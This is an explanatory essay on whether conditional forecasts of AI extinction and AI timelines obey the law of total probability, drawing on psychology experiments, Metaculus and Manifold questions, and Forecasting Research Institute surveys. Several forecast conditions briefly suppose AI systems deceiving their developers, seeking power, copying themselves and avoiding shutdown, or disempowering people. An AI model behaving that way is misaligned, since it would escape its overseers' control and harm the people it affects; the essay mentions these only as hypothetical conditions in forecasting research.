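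| Type of set | True conditional probability | Direct answer | Calculated from the other two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 35% | 70% |
| Medium | 67% | 63% | 93% |
| High | 89% | 82% | 103% |

The students clearly weren't dividing one answer by the other. Their direct answers were close to the truth, while the calculated figures were far too high and in the last row averaged more than 100%. Averaging ratios exaggerates this excess, because an answer for P(C) that is too low inflates the ratio disproportionately. But dividing the average answers instead still gives 61%, 86% and 93%.

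Most of the error in the low sets came from the students' estimates of the joint probability. Only 10% of the shapes had both features, but the students' average answer was 19%. Multiplying their average P(C) by their average direct conditional gives about 11%. Multiplication was more accurate only for the rarer combinations. In the high sets, it gives about 71%, while the direct joint answer was correct at 80%.

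If people use a separate process to answer conditional questions, their answers need not be consistent with their unconditional forecasts. This experiment suggests that the conditional forecast may be the more reliable of the two, at least when people have just seen the relevant cases.

Forecasters estimating the conditional probability of AI extinction have to suppose that the condition holds, because nobody has seen it happen. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) compared supposing something with learning it. They asked 60 Princeton students, in three groups of 20, how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group answered without supposing or learning anything first. The second supposed that Clinton had won, or lost, another swing state. The third saw the real result in that other state before answering.

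The average answers were 51%, 53% and 64% respectively. Supposing a result hardly changed the students' forecasts, but learning it changed them considerably. The students who learned the result also had a better average Brier score, 0.18 against 0.25. Answering 50% every time would also score 0.25. In two further experiments with decks of cards, each with 40 students, those who supposed a result were off by an average of 16 and 21 points, while those who learned it were off by 9 and 13.

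A forecaster who reacts too weakly to suppositions may still have a coherence gap of zero. If both conditional forecasts move the same fraction of the way towards P(U), their weighted average remains P(U).

### Naming a scenario

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, says that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description brings some amount of evidence to mind, its support, written s. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is then

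s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing an event A in more detail can bring more evidence to mind and so raise the probability people assign to it, even though the event is the same. Psychologists call this unpacking. When people separately estimate the chances of death from heart attack, cancer and other natural causes, the total usually exceeds their estimate for death from natural causes.

The noise model predicts this result too. Three separate estimates include d three times, while one estimate of the whole includes it once, so with d at 10% the parts should add up to 20 points more than the whole. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, noise can't explain why a single estimate changes when the description lists the examples. Typical examples tend to raise the estimate, and *The samplr package*, a description of software for modelling human judgement, notes that unlikely ones lower it. The effect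 seems to depend on which cases the wording brings to mind first.

Splitting an event into parts can also lower its total judged probability. Zhao, Shah and Osherson recount an Italian study in which one group of students judged how likely it was that Milan's cathedral is taller than Notre-Dame in Paris, while another group judged the reverse. All the students knew that the heights differ, so the two groups' averages should have added up to 100%, but they came to 72%.

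Evidence that people overestimate the parts of an unpacked event doesn't by itself show that their conditional forecasts will imply too high a probability of extinction, even though the law of total probability also splits extinction into two parts, extinction with the condition and extinction without it. In the Dublin experiment, the parts exceeded the whole by more than 20 points when students gave joint probabilities, but the excess disappeared when the same students gave P(C) and conditional probabilities for the same events.

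Weather may be a poor test of unpacking, though, because someone asked about rain hardly needs reminding that some days are cold. Unpacking should matter more if the question mentions something the person would otherwise have overlooked.

### The disjunction effect

The invented forecaster's 4% for extinction overall was below both conditional forecasts. Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported a similar pattern in people's choices in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked 98 students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play it again. The same students answered three versions of the question on different occasions. 69% wanted to play again when told that they had won the first round, and 59% when told that they had lost, but only 36% when they didn't know the result.

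Among the students who accepted both after a win and after a loss, 65% refused when they didn't know the result. This is stronger evidence of inconsistency than the overall percentages, which don't prove on their own that anyone was inconsistent. As few as 28% of the students might have accepted in both cases, and the others could reasonably have refused when they didn't know the result. Tversky and Shafir proposed that people had a clear reason to play again after a win and a different one after a loss, but that neither reason came to mind while the result was unknown.

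Later replications had mixed results. Anton Kühberger and colleagues found no disjunction effect for such gambles in a series of experiments in 2001. In 2021 Ziano and colleagues repeated two of the original problems with 890 online participants. They found the effect in a problem about paying to postpone a holiday decision until an exam result arrived, but not in the gambling problem. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task. It also concerns choices, and a person can refuse a gamble for reasons unrelated to probability.

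Some psychologists explain the disjunction effect with quantum probability, a mathematical framework from physics. If the order of the questions matters, it allows an event's probability to differ from the sum of its joint probabilities with a second event occurring and not occurring. Costello and Watts argue in their 2018 paper that this model doesn't fit people's probability estimates. For any pair of events, the model requires at least one of two sums of joint probabilities to equal the probability of the corresponding event. In their data, both sums were too high for weather events and for political events.

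### Predictions for AI extinction

None of these experiments asked about AI extinction, so applying their results to it requires inference. Most participants were students earning course credit, who answered dozens of questions in about half an hour. Forecasters who work on AI risk may have days to do research and can check their arithmetic. If more skilled forecasters are more coherent, superforecasters probably make smaller errors than the students did. But forecasters' errors about AI extinction could also be larger, because nobody has experienced anything like it, whereas the students had experienced thousands of days of weather.

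The biases in the noise model and the Bayesian sampler are too small to explain a large gap for a rare outcome. In both models, a person's average answer can't be lower than d. If someone's forecast of extinction averages 4%, their d is at most 4%, and in the sampler they would overstate P(C) by at most 4 points. With conditional forecasts of 20% and 5%, that error would produce a gap of at most 0.6 points, compared with 5.5 points in the invented example. The noise model would produce no gap on average. The Dublin students' joint probabilities suggest a d of about 23%, so anyone who consistently puts extinction below 1% must be much less noisy than those students or reasoning in some other way.

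Chance variation could matter more. Suppose a forecaster believes that the condition has a 10% chance, that extinction has a 10% chance if the condition occurs, and that extinction is otherwise impossible, which makes 1% overall. For each question, the forecaster imagines 20 new futures and reports the share in which the event occurs. When asked about extinction overall, 82% of such forecasters would imagine no extinctions and answer zero. But 77% would imagine the condition at least once when asked about it, and extinction at least once when asked about extinction given the condition, so those two answers would imply a probability above zero. At least 63% would have a positive gap, meaning that the implied probability exceeds the direct answer. The average gap would still be zero, because the few who did imagine an extinction when asked directly would answer 5% or more. So noisy forecasters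 could have a positive median gap on rare outcomes even if their answers are unbiased on average.

The experiments on supposing suggest a different problem, in which the conditional forecasts are too close to the unconditional one. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues think people may be unable to imagine how they would react if they really believed the condition, for example if they learned that lions were roaming the neighbourhood. An AI system escaping its developer's control for a month seems at least as hard to imagine. If forecasters cannot imagine their reaction to such an event, they would raise their estimates of extinction after it by more than their conditional forecasts had indicated.

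Unpacking should produce large positive gaps, but only for some conditions. A question about a developer losing control describes a route to extinction that a forecaster may not have considered when answering the unconditional question. A question about an AI law passing describes no such route, so it should produce a smaller gap. Unpacking could also explain an unconditional forecast that is lower than both conditional ones, if even the question about what happens without the condition reminds people of other dangers.

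Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking each forecaster the same questions on several occasions, with the unconditional question sometimes first and sometimes last. If noise causes the gap, each forecaster's gap should vary between occasions regardless of the order. If unpacking causes it, the unconditional forecast should be higher, and the gap smaller, when the unconditional question comes after the conditional ones.

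## What forecasting platforms show on AI questions

The laboratory experiments used questions about the weather and politics, but people also forecast AI on public websites, and about 1,900 of them have given a date for general AI on Metaculus alone. Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money, both publish conditional and unconditional forecasts that anyone can compare. However, nobody seems to have counted how many of the conditional AI questions on either site violate the law of total probability. In the closest study to an audit, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues searched Polymarket, another betting site, for markets that depend on one another and for arbitrage opportunities between them, but they did not examine conditional forecasts about AI. The evidence therefore consists of individual examples, which can show that inconsistencies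 occur but not how often.

### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. A pair links two existing questions, a parent (the condition) and a child (the outcome). Forecasters predict how the child will resolve if the parent resolves Yes and if it resolves No. In the example Metaculus (2023) gave at launch, the parent was whether Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave the fall a 56% probability if Bing reached 5% and a 44% probability if it didn't. Two people can agree on the probability of each event and still disagree about how the events are related, and Metaculus wanted to make such disagreements visible. The parent must be a yes-or-no question, but Metaculus later allowed child questions whose answer is a date or a number.

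When the parent question of a conditional pair resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition did not come true and scores only the other. Two AI pairs from the Metaculus *Conditional Cup* (2023) are examples of this. The tournament ran from October 2023 to December 2024 and added one pair a week, about 60 in all.

- In one pair, 28 people forecast whether a developer would pause the training of a language model because of a dangerous capability. Metaculus showed 3% if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running) before 2025, and 1% if none did. None did, so the 3% never received a score.
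- In the other, 11 people forecast an AI treaty between the US and China. Metaculus showed 1% if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The parent resolved Yes, so here the 5% went unscored.

Forecasters still get the best expected score by answering honestly on both branches, since they don't know in advance which one will count. But if the condition has a 2% chance of being met, the forecast for that branch will affect their score only one time in fifty, so they gain little by thinking hard about it.

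Forecasters don't have to make their answers to a conditional pair consistent with their answers to its parent and child questions. Metaculus scores each question separately, and its FAQ describes no check that the answers agree, although the site does require the probabilities in a multiple-choice question to add up to 100%. A forecaster who answers all four questions has some incentive to be coherent, because coherence can improve the total Brier score, but the gain may be as tiny as in the invented extinction example.

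Many people don't answer all four questions. Metaculus's *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a series about AI extinction risk, based on questions from a Forecasting Research Institute study. It has one question about the final outcome, four about earlier events, and four conditional pairs that connect those events to the outcome. In January 2025, 44 people had answered the main question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* Only 16 had answered one of the questions about earlier events, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* At least 28 people had therefore forecast the outcome without forecasting this condition.

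Which people answer matters a great deal, because those 44 forecasters disagreed widely, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If half of them were at 1% or below, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. The median for disempowerment was 7.9%. A coherent forecaster who gave that answer and 1% for the final outcome could put the outcome at no more than 12.7% if disempowerment happened. Someone who gives the final outcome a 37% chance overall could reasonably go far above that. If mostly such people answered the pair, its branches would look inconsistent with the 1% even if every one of them was coherent.

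### Stale forecasts

Old forecasts cause similar problems. Metaculus's community prediction is a median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones. But the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so if nobody makes a new forecast on a question, its community prediction stays the same whatever happens in the world.

Metaculus withdraws forecasts that people neither update nor reaffirm, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. That works well for a question that lasts a year. However, lbiii (2024), who wrote the main question in the extinction series, set it to stay open until 2100, so a forecast on it can stand for about seven and a half years. By October 2025 the question had 76 forecasters and its median had doubled to 2%. The increase could reflect changed minds or new forecasters, and a pair of questions that fewer people visit might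 not reflect either.

Conditional pairs also stop accepting forecasts before their child question does. In one pair, people forecast when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 if a member of Congress introduced legislation to limit language models before 2024, and when it would do so if none did. Metaculus closed both branches when the legislation question closed, although they could not resolve until OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. In the meantime, people could revise their forecasts on the child question but not on the branch still awaiting a result.

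### Refunded bets on Manifold

On a betting market such as Manifold, someone who notices a wrong price can normally profit by correcting it. This incentive is much weaker when the bet depends on an unlikely condition, because Manifold cancels the bet and returns the stake, less some fees, if the condition isn't met.

Suppose the condition has a 5% chance of happening. The market price implies a 20% chance of the outcome if it does, but a trader is sure the right figure is 10%. The trader can spend 80 mana, Manifold's play currency, on 100 shares that each pay 1 mana if the outcome doesn't occur. If the condition happens, these shares are worth 90 mana on average, a profit of 10. Since the condition has only a 5% chance, the expected profit is 0.5 mana. A 1% fee on the purchase is 0.8 mana. The trader therefore loses on average by correcting a price that is twice what it should be, and can't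 use the 80 mana until the condition resolves.

*How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes a 2024 Manifold market on whether Kamala Harris would win the presidential election, conditional on each possible running mate. Somebody had pushed the price for Gretchen Whitmer down to 38%. The author, a trader, spent 140 mana (14 to 20 cents) to bring it back to 44%, Harris's overall chance, and expected to lose about 3 mana when Harris picked someone else. Manifold's politics newsletter then cited Whitmer's price as evidence that she was a viable choice.

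The correction made the price more plausible but added no information about Whitmer, because the trader had copied the unconditional forecast. When a conditional price agrees with the unconditional one, it may therefore only be because someone adjusted it to match. Real money would give traders more reason to look for errors, but it would also make fees on refunded trades more expensive. Forecasting on Metaculus takes only time, so forecasters there don't face this deterrent.

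### Four pairs about AI

Manifold also has a market, *Conditional on the following events*, on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. It is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. It lists four conditions with two prices each, and three of them are enough to show a contradiction. The last column of the table gives the implied probability, or its possible range if there is no figure for P(C).

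| Condition | Outcome if it happens | Outcome if it does not | P(C) | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% | 34% | 16.8% |
| AI system shut down for power-seeking before 2050 | 45% | 13% | 66% | 34.1% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% | not given | 5% to 13% |

All three rows are about the same outcome, so they should agree on its unconditional probability. The first two differ by 17.3 points, so at least one must have a coherence gap of 8.6 points or more, whatever unconditional forecast we compare them with. The prices in this calculation come from different pages and may not date from the same day. Manifold had disempowerment at 34% in December 2025 and the shutdown at 66% in May 2025.

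The second and third rows conflict even without those figures, and their four conditional prices come from a single page. The revenue pair implies an unconditional probability of at most 13%, while the shutdown pair implies at least 13%. Both can hold only if the probability is exactly 13%, which would mean that revenue is certain to keep doubling and that no AI system will be shut down for seeking power.

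A trader could exploit this with four bets. Buying one share of the outcome on each side of the revenue question costs 13% or 5% of a mana, depending on which side counts, since Manifold refunds the other. Selling one share on each side of the shutdown question brings in 45% or 13%. The two shares that remain cancel out. Ignoring fees and the effect of the bets on prices, the profit is:

| | AI system shut down | No shutdown |
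|---|---|---|
| Revenue keeps doubling | 0.32 | 0 |
| Revenue does not | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The trader can't lose, but would have to wait until 2100 to gain a fraction of a mana per share. Only two people had traded in this market, for 230 mana in total, or roughly 23 to 33 cents at the rate in the Whitmer case. Five people had traded in the disempowerment market and eight in the shutdown market. The disempowerment market's price and its trading volume of 65 mana were the same in December 2025 as in March. These markets are good evidence that contradictory prices can survive in a neglected market, but the prices hardly represent the considered view of a crowd.

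The fourth pair comes from Metaculus and concerns the date of general AI. Its condition was that three or more leading AI labs would issue a joint statement committing to constrain their systems' capabilities before 2026. In June 2026, Metaculus showed these median dates from 15 forecasters:

- 16 May 2030 if the labs made the commitment
- 15 April 2028 if they didn't

In the same month, the child question had a median of February 2033 on Metaculus, from about 1,900 forecasters. A single forecaster could not coherently hold these views, because someone who thinks general AI will probably arrive by May 2030 whether or not the labs make a commitment must also think so overall. Metaculus had given the commitment a 10% chance in June 2025, which would put the implied median not much later than April 2028, almost five years before the child question's median.

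Averaging can push a crowd's overall forecast outside its two conditional ones, but it is an unlikely explanation here. The parent question had resolved No, so anyone answering in June 2026 should have given the same date for the "if no" branch as for the child question. Forecasters could no longer update the branches by then, but recent news doesn't explain the difference, because Metaculus's forecast for the child question at the end of October 2025 was June 2033, even further from the conditional forecasts. The 15 people who answered the pair may have expected general AI much sooner than the 1,900 did. Only their individual forecasts on the child question, if they made any, could confirm that.

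These four pairs can't show how common inconsistency is, because they aren't a random sample and three of them share an outcome and a tiny group of traders. Even a count of all such pairs would cover an unusual set of questions, since Metaculus encourages users to propose pairs whose two events seem to have an interesting relationship.

### The dispute over AGI timelines

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* pointed out that the median dates for weakly general AI and general AI were 57 months apart, while the direct forecast of the interval was 26 months. This mismatch has since become smaller. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecast weakly general AI for 3 September 2027 and general AI for 8 November 2030, about 38 months apart, and the direct forecast had a median of 28.1 months. The two dates had still been about 56 months apart in June 2026, so most of the improvement came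 from a rapid change in the forecast dates. The direct forecast has moved much less, with medians of 29.9 months in July 2025 and 32.8 in October 2025.

Metaculus is not a market, so a forecaster can't profit by betting one question against another. This makes one commenter's explanation, that there might be too few motivated traders to remove an arbitrage opportunity, less plausible than the others that commenters on the original post offered.

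The questions may define their terms differently. To count as weakly general AI, one system must pass a Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and the SAT's mathematics section, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. General AI requires a harder Turing test and the ability to assemble a model car, among other things. The direct question, Metaculus's *After a (weak) AGI is created* (2021), is how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The post's author found that it used the same definition as the question about general AI, despite the word "superintelligent". Forecasters who read only the title would probably give a longer interval, which would make the mismatch smaller. But forecasters with a stricter idea of weak AGI would count from a later date and give a shorter interval.

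Different people may also have answered each question. In the second half of 2026, the direct question had 357 forecasters and each of the other questions had at least 1,800, so more than 1,400 people who gave a date for weakly general AI had never forecast the interval. The people who did forecast the interval may not have kept their answers up to date. The direct question opened in December 2021 and closes in 2150, so by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast on it only after almost 13 years.

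Finally, there is the problem that medians don't subtract. Suppose a coherent forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Second future | 2029 | 2035 | 6 years |
| Third future | 2037 | 2039 | 2 years |
| Median | 2029 | 2035 | 2 years |

The median dates are six years apart, but the median interval is two years. This forecaster could consistently give all three medians, even though the mismatch would be larger than the one on Metaculus. The 57- and 26-month figures are therefore weaker evidence of incoherence than the pair about AI labs, where one person could not consistently hold all the published views.

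The published medians can't show which explanation is right, because each explanation could produce a direct answer shorter than the difference between the dates. Several could also apply at once, or partly cancel out. The reduction to 10 months in 2026 could mean that forecasters became more consistent, or just that new information moved the two dates closer together while the people who had answered the direct question didn't update their answers.

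With dated individual forecasts, researchers could look only at people who answered all three questions, which would remove the effect of different groups, and only at answers from the same week, which would remove most of the effect of stale forecasts. Removing differences in definition would require a new survey that gave everyone the same definition. To avoid the problem with medians, researchers could use that survey to ask each person for a probability distribution over pairs of dates and calculate the interval from it. If people's direct answers still differed from the calculated ones, their own forecasts would be inconsistent.

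## Forecasting Research Institute studies of AI extinction risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote the extinction questions that Metaculus and Manifold borrowed, has asked the same people for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) together. On those two sites, the answers to be compared come from different people at different times, so the institute's studies come closest to direct evidence about inconsistency in forecasts of AI extinction. However, the researchers wanted forecasts they could analyse, so they asked people to correct inconsistent answers, and they did not ask for P(U|not-C) in the extinction studies.

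### The Conditional Trees study

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the early events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000. They wrote 75 questions based on interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, then used one-minute forecasts to choose which to study in depth.

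In July 2023, eight superforecasters answered 13 questions, with instructions to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts on AI risk each answered three or six of these questions, chosen at random. Seven of the superforecasters later answered two more of the original 75 questions. The researchers had chosen superforecasters who doubted the risk and experts who worried about it. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

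After each question, the survey software checked whether P(U) was larger than P(C)P(U|C), the lower bound from the law of total probability. If it wasn't, the software prompted the forecaster to revise, but only once per question. The researchers later contacted anyone whose answers still failed the check.

McCaslin and colleagues list among the study's limitations that forecasters "often initially struggled" to give coherent answers, but they don't say how often. The typical mistake was to rate extinction and the condition together as more likely than extinction alone. Inexperience can't fully explain this, because the eight superforecasters had just spent two months on another study that asked for the same three probabilities.

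The mistake is also more striking than it sounds, because most answers were unlikely to fail this test. For the questions about 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' relative risks ran from 1 to 1.5, and the middle half of their values for P(C) ran from 5% to 50%. A relative risk of 1, which means the forecaster thinks the condition makes no difference, always passes, and a relative risk of 1.5 fails only if P(C) is above 67%.

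The test also misses any inconsistency that only a direct answer for P(U|not-C) would reveal. The software didn't test the upper bound either, but even at the experts' average of 17%, a forecast could violate that bound only if the condition's probability were above 83%.

### Published averages that break the bound

The superforecasters' averages fail the test that the software applied to each person's answers. McCaslin and colleagues published the group's P(C) and mean relative risk for every question. For a single forecaster, multiplying the two gives the share of extinction futures in which the condition happens, so the result can't be more than 1.

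| Condition | P(C) | Mean relative risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems deny many people access to money, voting, travel or the internet by 2030 ("administrative disempowerment") | 16% | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response is ineffectual | 6% | 23.2 | 1.4 |
| Developers or experts conclude, after a costly incident by 2030, that a top lab's AI was deceptive | 32% | 3.2 | 1.02 |
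| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for power-seeking by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 0.83 |

If the first row were one person's view, the condition would happen in 210% of the futures that end in extinction. Rounding could explain the excess over 1 in the third row, but not in the first two. For the questions about 2050 and later, the study's table describes P(C) as a geometric mean of odds, which is usually below the ordinary mean when most answers are under 50%, so an ordinary mean would probably make the second product even larger.

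The result in the first row is due to one forecaster, who gave administrative disempowerment a probability of only 0.5% but said it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. These answers are coherent, because the implied probability of both events is 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the forecaster's total risk of extinction. The other seven forecasters gave disempowerment a mean probability of 18% and a mean relative risk of about 1. Averaging all eight forecasters' answers combines one person's hundredfold increase with a mean probability of 16%, which comes almost entirely from the other seven.

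This is the negative covariance that makes a coherent crowd look inconsistent, but averaging relative risks exaggerates the apparent inconsistency, because it gives a hundredfold increase from 0.1% the same weight as one from a much higher starting point. If the other seven left their forecasts unchanged, the group's mean P(U|C) would be about 1.5%. Multiplying that by 16% gives 0.24%, just under the mean P(U) of 0.25%. The bound would then hold, though extinction would have to be nearly impossible without the condition.

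The experts' averages never break the bound, and their highest product is 0.86. For the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI, McCaslin and colleagues also published the average change in risk if the condition fails. The experts gave the condition a 54% chance, and put the risk at 1.4 times their unconditional estimate if it happened and 0.6 times if it didn't. The weighted average is 1.03, which is within rounding error of 1. However, the researchers had calculated each expert's P(U|not-C) from the other three numbers, so this shows only that averaging introduced little error here, not that the experts would have given those answers themselves.

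The hundredfold update may not have been a settled opinion. McCaslin and colleagues measure how informative a question is by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove, on average. For this forecaster, the share for the disempowerment question was 25% in the main survey but only 1.8% in the one-minute round two months earlier, with the same wording.

The superforecasters' other answers also changed between the two rounds. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between rounds was 0.37 for P(C) and only 0.2 for P(U|C). For later dates, it was 0.5 for P(C) and 0.92 for P(U|C). Some of the changes may reflect news, different wording or the extra time for thought. Still, a forecaster could pass the coherence test in both rounds while giving very different answers, so passing it doesn't show that an answer is reliable.

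### Sixteen scenarios

Between February and May 2024, seven of the superforecasters completed a more demanding exercise that combined four conditions: administrative disempowerment, the million deaths, the power-seeking AI, and a finding by experts that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be cheap and practical to make. Each condition could happen or not, so exactly one of 16 scenarios would occur. The forecasters estimated the probability of each scenario and of extinction in that scenario.

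The researchers made sure that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100%, and showed them the P(U) their answers implied. This tests the whole equality because the scenarios cover every branch. But the spreadsheet also displayed people's earlier forecasts, so they could adjust the scenarios until the implied P(U) matched. A match is therefore weak evidence that they had been coherent from the start.

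Five people kept their earlier P(U). The other two raised theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events since the main survey, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, could have caused these revisions. The second explanation would fit the laboratory evidence on unpacking, and would mean that both forecasters had been underestimating the risk implied by their own views. But at least seven months had passed, and no comparison group gave P(U) again without doing the exercise, so there is no way to separate the two explanations.

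The group's implied P(U) was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues attribute the increase to the two revisions, but these can't explain all of it.

The eight original forecasts of extinction added up to about 2%. The two people who later revised their forecasts contributed 1.1 points of this, so the person who didn't take part in the second exercise contributed between 0 and 0.9 points. The other seven people's original forecasts added up to between 1.1% and 2%. The revisions added 3.5 points, so the new total was between 4.6% and 5.5%, and the new mean was between 0.66% and 0.79%.

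| | Mean P(U) |
|---|---|
| Main survey, eight people | 0.25% |
| Effect of losing one person | −0.09 to +0.04 points |
| Effect of the two revisions | +0.50 points |
| Remainder | +0.15 to +0.28 points |
| Published figure, seven people | 0.94% |

The remainder most likely comes from averaging. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probability of each scenario across people, separately averaged the forecasts of extinction in it, and multiplied the two averages. As with administrative disempowerment, this can combine one person's high probability for a scenario with another's high forecast of extinction in it. If any of the seven gave a final P(U) that didn't match their scenario forecasts, that would also contribute. Weighting each person's forecasts of extinction by their own scenario probabilities would have removed the effect of averaging.

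The published tree is coherent because its overall risk is calculated from its own branches. In one branch, the million deaths and the dangerous pathogens both occur. The chance of that is 2.82%, and the chance of extinction if it happens is 6.21%, or 6.6 times the overall 0.94%. But 0.94% overstates the superforecasters' own estimate of extinction risk, since it is at least a fifth or so higher than the average of what the seven of them believed.

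### Roots of Disagreement

The eight superforecasters had previously taken part in the study reported in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for questions that would explain their disagreement. They also forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

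Unlike the later study, this one reports a count of inconsistent answers. Participants gave 647 sets of P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) on 37 possible conditions, and the researchers asked them to revise any incoherent set. Six sets remained incoherent or came from people who declined to revise. The researchers dropped these and seven others that implied a P(U|not-C) of exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but which they considered highly implausible. The 13 dropped sets were 2% of the total, and four of them came from a single question about whether superforecasters would change their minds.

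Rosenberg and colleagues think 2% is what one would expect from competent people who made a few honest mistakes. But 2% understates how often people are incoherent, because it leaves out everyone who corrected their answers when asked. The same superforecasters needed prompting a couple of months later, so many more may have been incoherent at first.

They also remark that a chimp throwing darts would sometimes produce a coherent set of forecasts. Random forecasts would be coherent half the time. For any given P(C), the coherent values of P(U) span a range of width 1 − P(C), which averages one half if P(C) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the one-sided test in the Conditional Trees study, random forecasts would pass three times in four. A low failure rate is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially as many participants thought some conditions had no bearing on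 the risk. Four of the sceptics, for instance, said that very rapid economic growth would leave their forecast unchanged.

The seven borderline sets may not be ordinary typing errors either. Someone whose P(U) is too low can fix it by raising it to exactly P(C)P(U|C), which implies that P(U|not-C) is zero. If some of the seven arose this way, the original answers were incoherent, and respondents who were asked to revise them gave coherent answers they didn't believe.

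Another possible repair is to change P(U) for only one question. The study's public dataset, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, comes with a warning that a participant's P(U) can differ between conditions because people changed their forecasts during the study. Such changes are reasonable over eight weeks, but they mean that the coherence test compared each conditional forecast only with the P(U) recorded beside it. A participant with two different values of P(U) on the same day would have passed.

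The report on the study quotes values of P(U|not-C), including one for a concerned participant with the alias Vincent. Vincent gave very rapid economic growth by 2070 a 35% chance, and catastrophe a 60% chance if that growth happened. The report lists the chance of catastrophe without it as 13.9%. By the law of total probability, these figures give exactly Vincent's overall forecast of 30.0%, because the study asked for only three of the four probabilities and the 13.9% follows from those. Measuring the coherence gap would require Vincent's own answer for the risk without rapid growth, which might have been 13.9%, 10% or 25%.

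The individual answers also confirm that averages can break the bound in more than one study. One condition was that evaluators would find an AI capable of copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Two sceptics said this would raise their forecasts from 0.02% and 0.5% to 5%, or by factors of 250 and ten. They gave the condition chances of only 0.1% and 3.5% respectively, so both were coherent. Even if the other nine sceptics had relative risks of zero, the mean relative risk for all 11 would be 23.6. Multiplying that by the group's mean P(C) of 5.4% gives 1.3, again above the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly report medians, which hide this problem but have other inconsistencies.

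### Later surveys on biological risk and the economy

In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

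If "baseline" means the risk with nothing assumed, a single forecaster who predicts a fivefold increase can coherently give the capabilities at most a 20% chance of arriving, so one who expects them soon is incoherent. If it means the risk with models as they were, it is closer to P(U|not-C) and sets no such limit, but a forecaster who expects the capabilities soon should then have an unconditional forecast well above 0.3%.

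The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, concerned a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, an outbreak would be twice as likely. After they saw the first trial's results, most lowered their forecasts slightly, and the group's forecasts moved closer together. The election experiment with Princeton students suggests that people may not react to evidence as they had said they would. Studies like this could test whether the same is true of real evidence about AI, if the trial produced a result on which forecasters had already given a conditional forecast.

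The institute's expert panel illustrates a different problem, which concerns the probability of the condition, P(C). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts. One question set out slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The institute at first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. But a panellist who is sure that 50% of the panel will choose moderate progress and 30% will choose rapid progress would answer 30% for rapid progress, while thinking it has no chance of being the most popular choice. Using such answers as P(C) could make coherent forecasts look incoherent.

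Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same kind of scenarios but asked for the probability that each would be the experts' most common choice. They also asked for unconditional forecasts and forecasts conditional on each of the three scenarios, so their survey includes the conditional forecasts missing from the extinction studies. The survey covers economic outcomes, such as growth and the share of American adults in the labour force.

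Even here, the law of total probability does not apply directly, because respondents gave medians rather than means. Karger and colleagues illustrate their analysis with a hypothetical forecaster who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of about 8% a year in that case and about 2% otherwise. The weighted average of 4.4% is the correct overall mean, but the correct overall median is only about 2.6%, because most of the probability lies around 2%. Treating the medians as means would therefore suggest a gap of 1.8 percentage points in a coherent forecast.

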